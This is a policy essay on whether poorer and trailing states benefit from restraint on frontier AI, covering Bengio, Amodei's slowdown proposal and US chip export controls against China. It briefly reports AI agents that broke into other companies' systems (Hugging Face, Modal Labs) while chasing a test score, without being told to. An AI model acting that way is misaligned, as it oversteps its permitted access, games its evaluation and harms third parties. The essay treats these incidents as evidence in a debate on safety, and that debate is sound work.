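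The harm must also fall on the trailing state, since *L* is that country's own loss. Pandemics clearly meet this condition, and they may hurt poor countries more than rich ones. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. Cyberattacks also cross borders. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware gang crippled its finance ministry. But the argument doesn't cover every danger attributed to AI. If one great power uses AI to dominate another, the first gains and the second loses, so fear of that outcome gives them no common interest in a limit.

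Restraint also has to reduce the risk, and here China's position differs most from Malawi's. The best Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind, so if only American companies stopped, a Chinese developer could soon reach the same dangerous capability, and *d* would be small. A limit would work almost as well without Malawi's signature as with it. The argument therefore depends heavily on restraint by the United States and China, and very little on restraint by most other countries. The two would also need a way to check on each other, and Singer calls the science of verification nascent in his question-and-answer article with Leicht for Carnegie.

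### Who makes the argument

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is probably the best-known advocate of this argument. He works in Canada, which counts as a trailing state because it has no frontier AI company. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

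The writers reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. They judged that the AI systems of the time were not capable of escaping human control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely that was to change. They made no policy recommendations, so a government can accept all their findings and still oppose a slowdown.

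Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, Bengio and other Western researchers have written joint statements with Chinese colleagues. The Chinese participants include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Xue Lan, who later moderated the panel in Hong Kong. In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it, whoever pays. They also wanted developers to show that models above certain capability thresholds were safe before deploying them.

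These statements are good evidence that some Chinese experts do not regard frontier safety as an American pretext. They are weaker evidence of the Chinese government's view, because the scientists signed as individuals. The Venice signatories came almost entirely from China, North America, Europe and Singapore, so the dialogues have connected experts from the two leading AI powers but left out most of the countries that the argument is supposed to protect.

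Yao and Bengio also signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, proposed that the ban last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed. In September 2025, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN a related appeal for red lines on AI. Its supporters included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia.

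The proposed ban would set the same limit for every country and would stop the United States first, so it is hard to describe as a way of preserving the American lead. Its weak point is how it might be used later, because someone would have to decide when scientists broadly agreed, and the call doesn't specify who.

### The employees' letter

Many people who build frontier models share the concern. On 28 July 2026 some of them published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help create the tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter does not ask for a slowdown now.

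SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the open letter on its first day, all from companies building frontier models. The number later approached 1,400. The employers the article names are American, except for a small laboratory in London. Many researchers at such companies grew up in China or India, but the letter still represents the leading state's industry and addresses its government. OpenAI endorsed the letter and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An engineer at DeepSeek could share the signatories' fears and still not want the US government to design the tools for slowing AI development.

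Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so none of them slows down. The United States and China face a similar problem. Kenya does not, but it bears part of the risk that the others create, so it has reason to want them to reach an agreement, and perhaps to resent being left out of the talks.

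### Amodei's essay

Amodei signed the letter, and on 12 September he called for an actual slowdown. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems while trying to score well on a test. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack on that scale would affect trailing states such as Brazil and Kenya as well as the United States.

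Training continues under his plan. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

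The essay also warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the reasons. Amodei expects developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies are careful to prevent. Even if they avoid an accident, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and he wants to keep China short of chips.

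The slowdown and the chip controls are consistent if one sees the lead as time the leader can use for safety work. In the earlier example, where the follower is a year behind, a leader that halves its speed loses its lead after two years, at a level it would otherwise have reached after one. It has used up its whole lead to gain one extra year for safety work. If chip controls halve the follower's speed too, the leader can continue at half speed without losing its lead for as long as the controls work.

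Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. A lead of about four months over China is too short to provide that much time. The rest has to come from China agreeing to slow down or from controls that hold it back, so in practice slowing China is a central part of the plan.

Anthropic gave another reason for combining the two in an earlier essay about AI leadership in 2028. It argued that the United States would be most likely to engage successfully with China on safety if it kept its advantage in computing power. This is plausible, because China would have more reason to bargain if it could not win the race. But the United States would have less reason to offer anything in return once it was far ahead, and China would have to trust it to still want a deal.

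### How the plan looks from China

A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from the essay that its purpose is to hold China back. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's forecast that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. If American companies were using their lead to slow down and work on safety, the lead should shrink. Amodei may have meant that the United States should widen its lead first and use it later, but he treats the lead as a limit on how much democracies may slow down and does not require them to slow down by that much. His warning about drones would also justify chip controls even if AI were perfectly safe.

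Amodei's past views support only part of the accusation. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he was already calling for tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. The controls were therefore an aim in their own right, which supports the Chinese reading. But he had argued for them openly and did not need a safety plan as cover, so he is unlikely to have invented his fear of losing control of AI to get them.

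In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) thinks that many Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's view to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. She told him Amodei believes that democracy is better than dictatorship and that AI will bring enormous power, so democracies should stay ahead. The man could hardly believe that there was nothing more to it.

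She also describes a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in China. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year and fears that a few companies will control most resources. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is as worried about powerful AI as many Americans who want a slowdown, but the disaster he fears is Anthropic having a permanent lead. In his view, chip controls that widened the lead would increase the risk they were supposed to reduce.

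### Objections from people who share the fear

In October 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, criticised Amodei's strategy of keeping democracies ahead in AI. Tegmark argued that if nobody knows how to control the most powerful AI, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Bauschard finds a similar contradiction in Amodei's 2026 essay, which warns that AI may escape its makers' control when discussing safety but assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it when discussing China.

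Amodei can answer that it does matter who builds AI, because a careful developer is less likely to lose control of it than a careless one. But this is harder to accept given his own evidence that the July incident happened at an American company and that milder ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He would need to show that Chinese developers are considerably less careful.

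A wider lead could also provoke China. Bauschard, who agrees that democracies must keep up with China, cites a warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. If that warning is right, the chip controls might allow more time for safety research but also raise the risk of war.

The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's account of the scale of the risk and concludes that governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on how to verify limits, and it wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. Many of those states would presumably be poor countries with weak hospitals and old computer systems, and they have no role in Amodei's second step. Karpf (2026),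 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues that a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not set the pace.

In November, Amodei again supported coordination with China on safety alongside export controls, and he praised a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps both countries regardless of which is ahead, and unlike the chip controls, it does not require either to fall behind.

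### Present harms first

Many critics in and from trailing states object that advocates of restraint focus on the wrong dangers. In 2023 the Ethiopian-born computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause. They argued that its signatories were worrying about imaginary future systems while companies exploited workers and concentrated power. In January of that year, Time magazine had reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. A government that cannot afford computing power may also regard exclusion from AI as more urgent than the behaviour of models it has never used.

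One reply is that the dangers have become less speculative since 2023. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs without being told to. Both companies are based in New York, though, so the incident is better evidence of how likely such attacks are than of how much harm they would do in Nairobi.

A better reply is that a poor country can often support both AI restraint and AI development. Incident reporting and independent testing can uncover a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as its help with a cyberattack, and Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS combined safeguards with investment in developing countries. Both still take officials' time, and a ministry with five people working on AI may reasonably assign all of them to schools and clinics. The country could still vote for a limit on the largest training runs, since the United States and China would have to do most of the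 enforcement, but it would have good reason to ask first what access to AI its own citizens would keep.

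## What United States chip controls show about intent

Since October 2022 the United States has decided who may buy the best AI chips, so other governments already have some evidence of how their access changes when Washington considers a technology dangerous. These controls are also the main evidence for the claim that AI restraint is containment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them and claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology as well as those made at home, which matters because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

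### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needed a way to tell chips that can train large AI models from ordinary ones. Its main measure, total processing performance, multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Including the length keeps the score about the same when a chip works on shorter numbers, since it can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and its score is about 15,800 either way.

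The October 2022 rule drew the line at a score of 4,800.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Score (times 16) | Compared with the line of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4 percent above |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | More than three times |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |

The A100 was the standard chip for training AI when BIS wrote the rule, and its score is so close to the 4,800 threshold that BIS almost certainly chose that number to cover it. Nvidia built the H20 for China after the rules changed.

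### Tighter rules, 2022 to January 2025

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia lowered that speed on the A100 and H100 and legally sold the slower versions to Chinese companies. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these slower chips. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

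A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-speed condition and added a lower band of controlled chips. For a chip as large as Nvidia's H20, that band began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. That December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to stay below a control threshold and still enable Chinese AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. The 2023 rule also required licences for more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

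In December 2024 BIS targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted the fast memory that such chips need and many more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and it put about 140 companies on a list of restricted buyers. BIS said part of the package was meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, extended the system to the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. Eighteen allies and partners could buy freely. Most other countries, including India, could each import the equivalent of up to about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027 without special authorisation. That was about a quarter as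 many chips as xAI's Colossus had. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American allies had protested. The decision left exporters unsure whether they needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that they did, and that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

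### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence too, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The government's concern had some technical basis. The H20 calculates slowly but moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which helps when running a trained model. The performance score in the export rules doesn't measure memory speed.

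The government reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the H20 in a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China enough of Nvidia's fourth-best chip would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of what they earned from such sales, down from the 20 percent he had first asked for.

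In November 2025, during the trade truce that followed, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on BIS's lists. In exchange, China suspended some of its own controls.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. The federal prosecutor in the case said that whoever controlled these chips would control AI, and whoever controlled AI would control the future.

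BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now began to judge each application separately. According to the law firm Pillsbury, approval requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, that the buyer screen out unauthorised remote users, and that shipments of a product to China not exceed half of what its American customers have received. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but because the chips had to go through an American laboratory, the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan.

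The volume cap is evidence of the government's purpose. Checks on buyers would be enough if the government only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese army. A cap makes sense if the government also cares how much computing power China has compared with the United States, or if it wants American customers to get their chips first.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing over the internet was not an export. A company in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 could therefore use thousands of them in a data centre in Malaysia.

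BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed that route. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, although some news reports said that it applied as soon as BIS released the text on 16 November. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule is "interim final", so it applies even though the public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

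The restriction applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies computing power with a combined score above 12 million to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 chip scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Running at 40 percent of full speed, that many chips would take more than a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin, and about four months to match the training of DeepSeek's V3. A Chinese start-up can therefore still rent enough computing power to build a useful model, but a company at the frontier will need a licence or other chips.

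The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sales are reported. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company there needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), describes this as a deliberate advantage for American cloud companies and recommends the change to investors as deregulation. The change is deregulation for most countries, because BIS formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's caps and its control on model weights in the same document.

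It also gives American officials a lot of discretion over the five countries. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export system. Singapore was put on the list even though it had cooperated with the United States. American agents and Singaporean police had inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, the year before, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

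A country's position can also improve quickly. In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of two groups of countries under closer control and into one with "enhanced favorable treatment". The Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Brazil has no such investment programme to offer, so its government has a reason to prefer a published rule, even one it dislikes, to a system of favours.

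China's response focused on the effect on trade. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry also accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. That complaint makes sense only if the two leaders can bargain over chip controls.

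### What officials said the controls were for

In October 2022, BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human-rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States used to be satisfied with staying a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fundamental technologies such as advanced chips. In an April 2023 speech, he denied that the controls were a technology blockade.

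| Date | Purpose in the official document | What a politician or official said |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Weapons, military decisions, human-rights abuses | Sullivan: as large a lead as possible |
| December 2024 | Impair production of advanced chips | Raimondo: trying to hold China back is a "fool's errand" |
| 2025 | April: keep the H20 out of Chinese supercomputers | Lutnick, in July: get Chinese developers addicted to American technology |
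| November 2026 | Stop companies from China and similar countries using American chips to train advanced models | John Moolenaar, House committee chairman: protect America's lead |

Raimondo argued that American investment mattered more than controls, even as her department tightened them. Moolenaar, whose statement appears in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), leads a congressional committee and did not write the rule. But the Trump administration uses the same language. Its July 2025 AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", recommended denying adversaries access to advanced computing power.

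A military purpose is easy to combine with a wish for a large lead. A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks, and an American official may assume that the Chinese army can get whatever a Chinese company builds. If that is true, the United States can keep the army behind only by keeping every Chinese laboratory behind. The November 2026 rule follows this reasoning. It lists weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation as dangers, but no longer human-rights abuses, and it restricts all companies from the listed countries, whoever their customers are.

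### Security, containment or bargaining

Officials who defend the controls as a narrow security measure can point to how much the controls leave unrestricted. China imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, most of them ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. Even the remote-access rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and videos. An American government trying to stunt the whole Chinese economy would probably not have included that exemption.

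Within AI, though, the controls were never narrow. From 2022, Chinese hospitals and arms makers both needed a licence for the best chips, and both could expect a refusal. BIS did not name any step, such as opening laboratories to inspectors, that China could take to end the controls. The H200 decision is also hard to explain on military grounds. If an A100 was too dangerous for China in 2022, so is an H200 in 2026, which has three times the score. Nvidia now sells Americans a better chip, but that does not make the H200 less useful to a weapons laboratory, which needs only enough computing power for its work.

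The theory that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI as a whole explains the rules of 2022 to 2024 much better. It accounts for their countrywide scope, the attack on chip production and Sullivan's goal of a large lead. The H200 sales fit this theory poorly too, since selling a rival more computing power tends to shrink the lead. Lutnick answered that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia will not help Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to replace it. Someone who wants China to stay behind could sincerely believe that, and the volume cap suits such a strategy. But the strategy doesn't require the 25 percent payment, because giving the US Treasury a share of the price doesn't change what an H200 can do in China.

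The payments, the magnets and the suspended ownership rule all point to bargaining, with the US government treating access to technology as something to trade. Bargaining does not explain the earlier rules, because the Biden administration refused to trade them. Raimondo said in Beijing in August 2023 that the United States did not negotiate over national security.

The events of November 2026 show why it is hard to find a single intention behind the chip controls. BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. The timing could have been meant to gain leverage, or the government could have decided to act despite the talks. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips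 in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such a thing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had just accused Lutnick's department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. So one part of the government may have been protecting the relationship with Beijing while others were tightening the controls.

China's accusation that the United States means to hold it back is therefore largely right about chips and frontier AI under Biden, and half right since. It goes too far in alleging a steady plan to keep China poor or weak. BIS was worried that chips would reach China through the five countries on the new list, and was not trying to keep Malaysia or Brazil backward. Washington openly wants these countries to build on American technology, so their complaint about dependence is better founded than one about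 containment would be.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The controls have left Chinese companies short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged in a technical report that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had trained with less computation. A month later Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote enormous amounts to research.

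Smuggling offset part of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The middle estimate is more than three times the number of chips in the Indian government's scheme at the end of 2025. Megaspeed may add to the total.

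Chinese chips have replaced American ones more slowly. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output that year was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, and he expected the share to fall to 2 percent by 2027. McGuire supports the controls, but even if Huawei's share were several times his estimate, it would still be far behind Nvidia. Huawei had also relied on processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, ordered through another company. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring chip factories to carry out more checks.

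The controls have had a much smaller effect on models than on chips. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The four-month lag of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, is a slightly different measure, but the gap has not widened as the worked example predicts when only the follower slows down.

This doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The controls have also always been looser in practice than on paper. Chinese companies stocked up on the slower versions of the A100 and H100 before October 2023, bought H20s until April 2025 and rented chips abroad until November 2026. They also learned to get more out of limited chips, and they could study published American methods. A chip shortage may matter more from now on if progress depends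 on running thousands of AI agents to do research, since every agent needs chips for as long as it works.

### Chip controls and safety agreements

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its licensing decisions on what the chip can do, who will use it and where the buyer's parent company is based, not on how carefully the buyer trains its models. A Chinese laboratory that let outside experts test every system before release would still face the restrictions, while a reckless company in Texas could buy as many chips as it could afford. The controls may reduce some dangers by keeping powerful AI from some users, but they are not a safety agreement because they impose no mutual duties.

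The Diffusion Rule came closest to making chip access depend on AI safety, because foreign data centres could get better access by meeting security standards. Those standards mainly protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion. A company that met all of them could still have trained a model that escaped its control.

Evidence of hostile intent behind the chip rules therefore counts against a safety proposal to the extent that the proposal relies on those rules. It counts heavily against the plan of Amodei, who would keep the controls and expects them to widen the American lead. It is very weak evidence about the motives of Bengio and Andrew Yao, who want a ban on superintelligence that would apply to both countries. But an official in Beijing would have to rely on the US government to help enforce that ban, and the same government prohibited sales of the H20 chip to China in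 April 2025 and agreed to allow them in July.

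## How to tell conviction from bargaining

American negotiators have their own reason for distrust. When a Chinese official calls a proposed limit containment and claims an equal right to AI for every country, he may believe it, he may be seeking more concessions in return for China's agreement, or both. A trade union that thinks its members are underpaid complains most loudly during wage talks, so the timing of a complaint doesn't show that it is insincere.

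It is harder to tell what a government believes than what a union believes, because the people in a government disagree. Here, a state is sincere about a claim if the people who decide its policy would act on it even when doing so hurt their interests. China claims that the United States uses restraint to hold it back, that every country is entitled to AI, and that China takes the dangers of frontier AI seriously. These claims need separate checks because China's leaders could believe any one of them without the others.

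### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages. Suppose a ministry asks a fund for computing power and knows how much it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund wants to supply exactly that amount, but the ministry always wants 0.1 more. If the fund believed precise figures, the ministry would inflate them, so the fund learns to ignore them.

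The fund can still learn something from a vague message. Suppose the ministry's need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it always wants 0.1 more than it needs. It can then credibly tell the fund whether its need is below or above 0.3. The fund gives 0.15 if the ministry says "low" and 0.65 if it says "high", the middle of each range. A ministry that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. But once the ministry wants at least 0.25 more than it needs, the fund can learn nothing from what it says. Speeches about equal rights are therefore least informative between governments whose interests are furthest apart, such as China's and America's.

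In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a leader can show that he means what he says. He can sink costs by spending up front, for instance to move troops to a border. Or he can tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he goes back on his word, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. Either works only if a bluffer would be less willing to do it, so an act that a bluffer would enjoy anyway proves nothing, even if it looks like a sacrifice.

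### A numerical example

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a state's action should change their belief that the state is sincere. They multiply their starting odds of sincerity by the probability that a sincere state would take that action, divided by the probability that a posturing state would. The table starts from even odds, and all its percentages are invented.

| What the observer sees | Sincere states that would do this | Posturing states that would do this | Belief afterwards that the state is sincere |
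|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A costly act | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No costly act | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| An act that also pays off for other reasons | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The speech is weak evidence of conviction because almost any government would give it. Two acts that require sacrifice would raise the probability of conviction to 90 percent if they were independent, but acts by the same government seldom are. Most of China's conduct on AI belongs in the last row of the table because the state gains something else from it, though how much it gains is disputed.

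### What officials write in Chinese

The charge of containment also appears in texts written for Chinese readers, which suggests that it isn't just a story for foreigners. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is guidance for Chinese developers and users from a national standards committee, which works under the internet regulator. An engineer would consult it to learn how to test a model. Between entries on faulty software components and on AI agents with too many permissions, it lists a risk that certain countries will use technological monopolies and export controls to create "development barriers" and maliciously cut off chips, software and tools.

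Chinese officials and experts tell foreign audiences nearly the same thing about containment as they tell domestic ones. A report on global AI governance by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body whose contributors include British and German academics, criticises export controls and technological blockades and adds that they may weaken the countries that impose them.

The claim to a universal right looks less like conviction. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine. He begins by describing AI as the main arena of technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers (translated in Cowhig, 2026). He quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI. He mentions the well-being of all humanity and equitable development in the third of his eight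 points, after AI's place as a strategic industry and the need for self-reliance. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, goes further and argues that China's leaders see AI primarily as a way to raise the country's global standing.

That isn't quite a contradiction. A government can want to lead and also want others to have the technology, particularly if they get it from China. (The English report in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) kept Chen's point about competition too, so nobody was hiding it.)

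Comparing texts has a serious limit. Chinese officials know that foreigners translate what they publish, so a magazine essay is not the same as a private remark. Consistency may also reflect discipline instead of belief, since a party that controls its newspapers can repeat the same message for years. The lack of a large gap between the two versions is therefore only weak evidence of sincerity, though a large gap would have been strong evidence of posturing.

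### Open models, training places and unbought chips

Chinese companies had reasons besides conviction to give away models that cost a great deal to train, even though doing so looks like a sunk cost. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill, talent, investors and customers for Chinese cloud services as benefits. It also points out that a company short of chips cannot easily serve millions of users while training its next model, so it loses less by letting others run the current one. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release spreads Chinese technical standards and builds a market for Chinese chips. Trivium China, a consultancy, calls the popularity of these models a once-in-a-generation chance to bring other countries onto Chinese technology.

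China would have allowed most of these releases even if it cared nothing for Kenya's right to AI. The releases still help Kenya, but they will be useful evidence of conviction only when openness starts to hurt China, for example when its best model is ahead of every American one.

Money for developing countries would be a clearer sign of conviction, because a government that was only bargaining would rather keep it. Xi's promises of July 2026 are too recent to judge, and 5,000 training places over five years would not strain China's budget even if it delivered them all. Trivium China (2026) is sceptical of the new cooperation organisation because earlier Chinese-led technology bodies have a patchy record and China has abandoned several. But a failure to deliver would not prove that Xi was insincere. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a similar point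 about US-China AI talks, where leaders may sincerely want something but have no agency able to carry it out.

The chips are the strangest case. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong by mid-July 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China might have been expected to buy as many as it could after Washington agreed to license the sales.

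Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, and much of the reluctance came from Beijing. According to the Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a company had to ask its own government for permission and state how many chips it wanted and why. Officials were considering a total of under 200,000. Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

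Turning away chips during a shortage is a sacrifice, even if companies could use some of them in data centres abroad. Beijing might accept it to avoid depending on a supply it believes Washington will cut off again, especially as Lutnick had said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. But it might also want to protect Huawei from a better competitor, whatever it believes about American motives. The refusal supports the view that Beijing distrusts American supply, but doesn't show much about why. It also weakens China's complaint about the shortage, because Beijing cannot blame Washington for all of it while sending chips back.

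### China's own export controls

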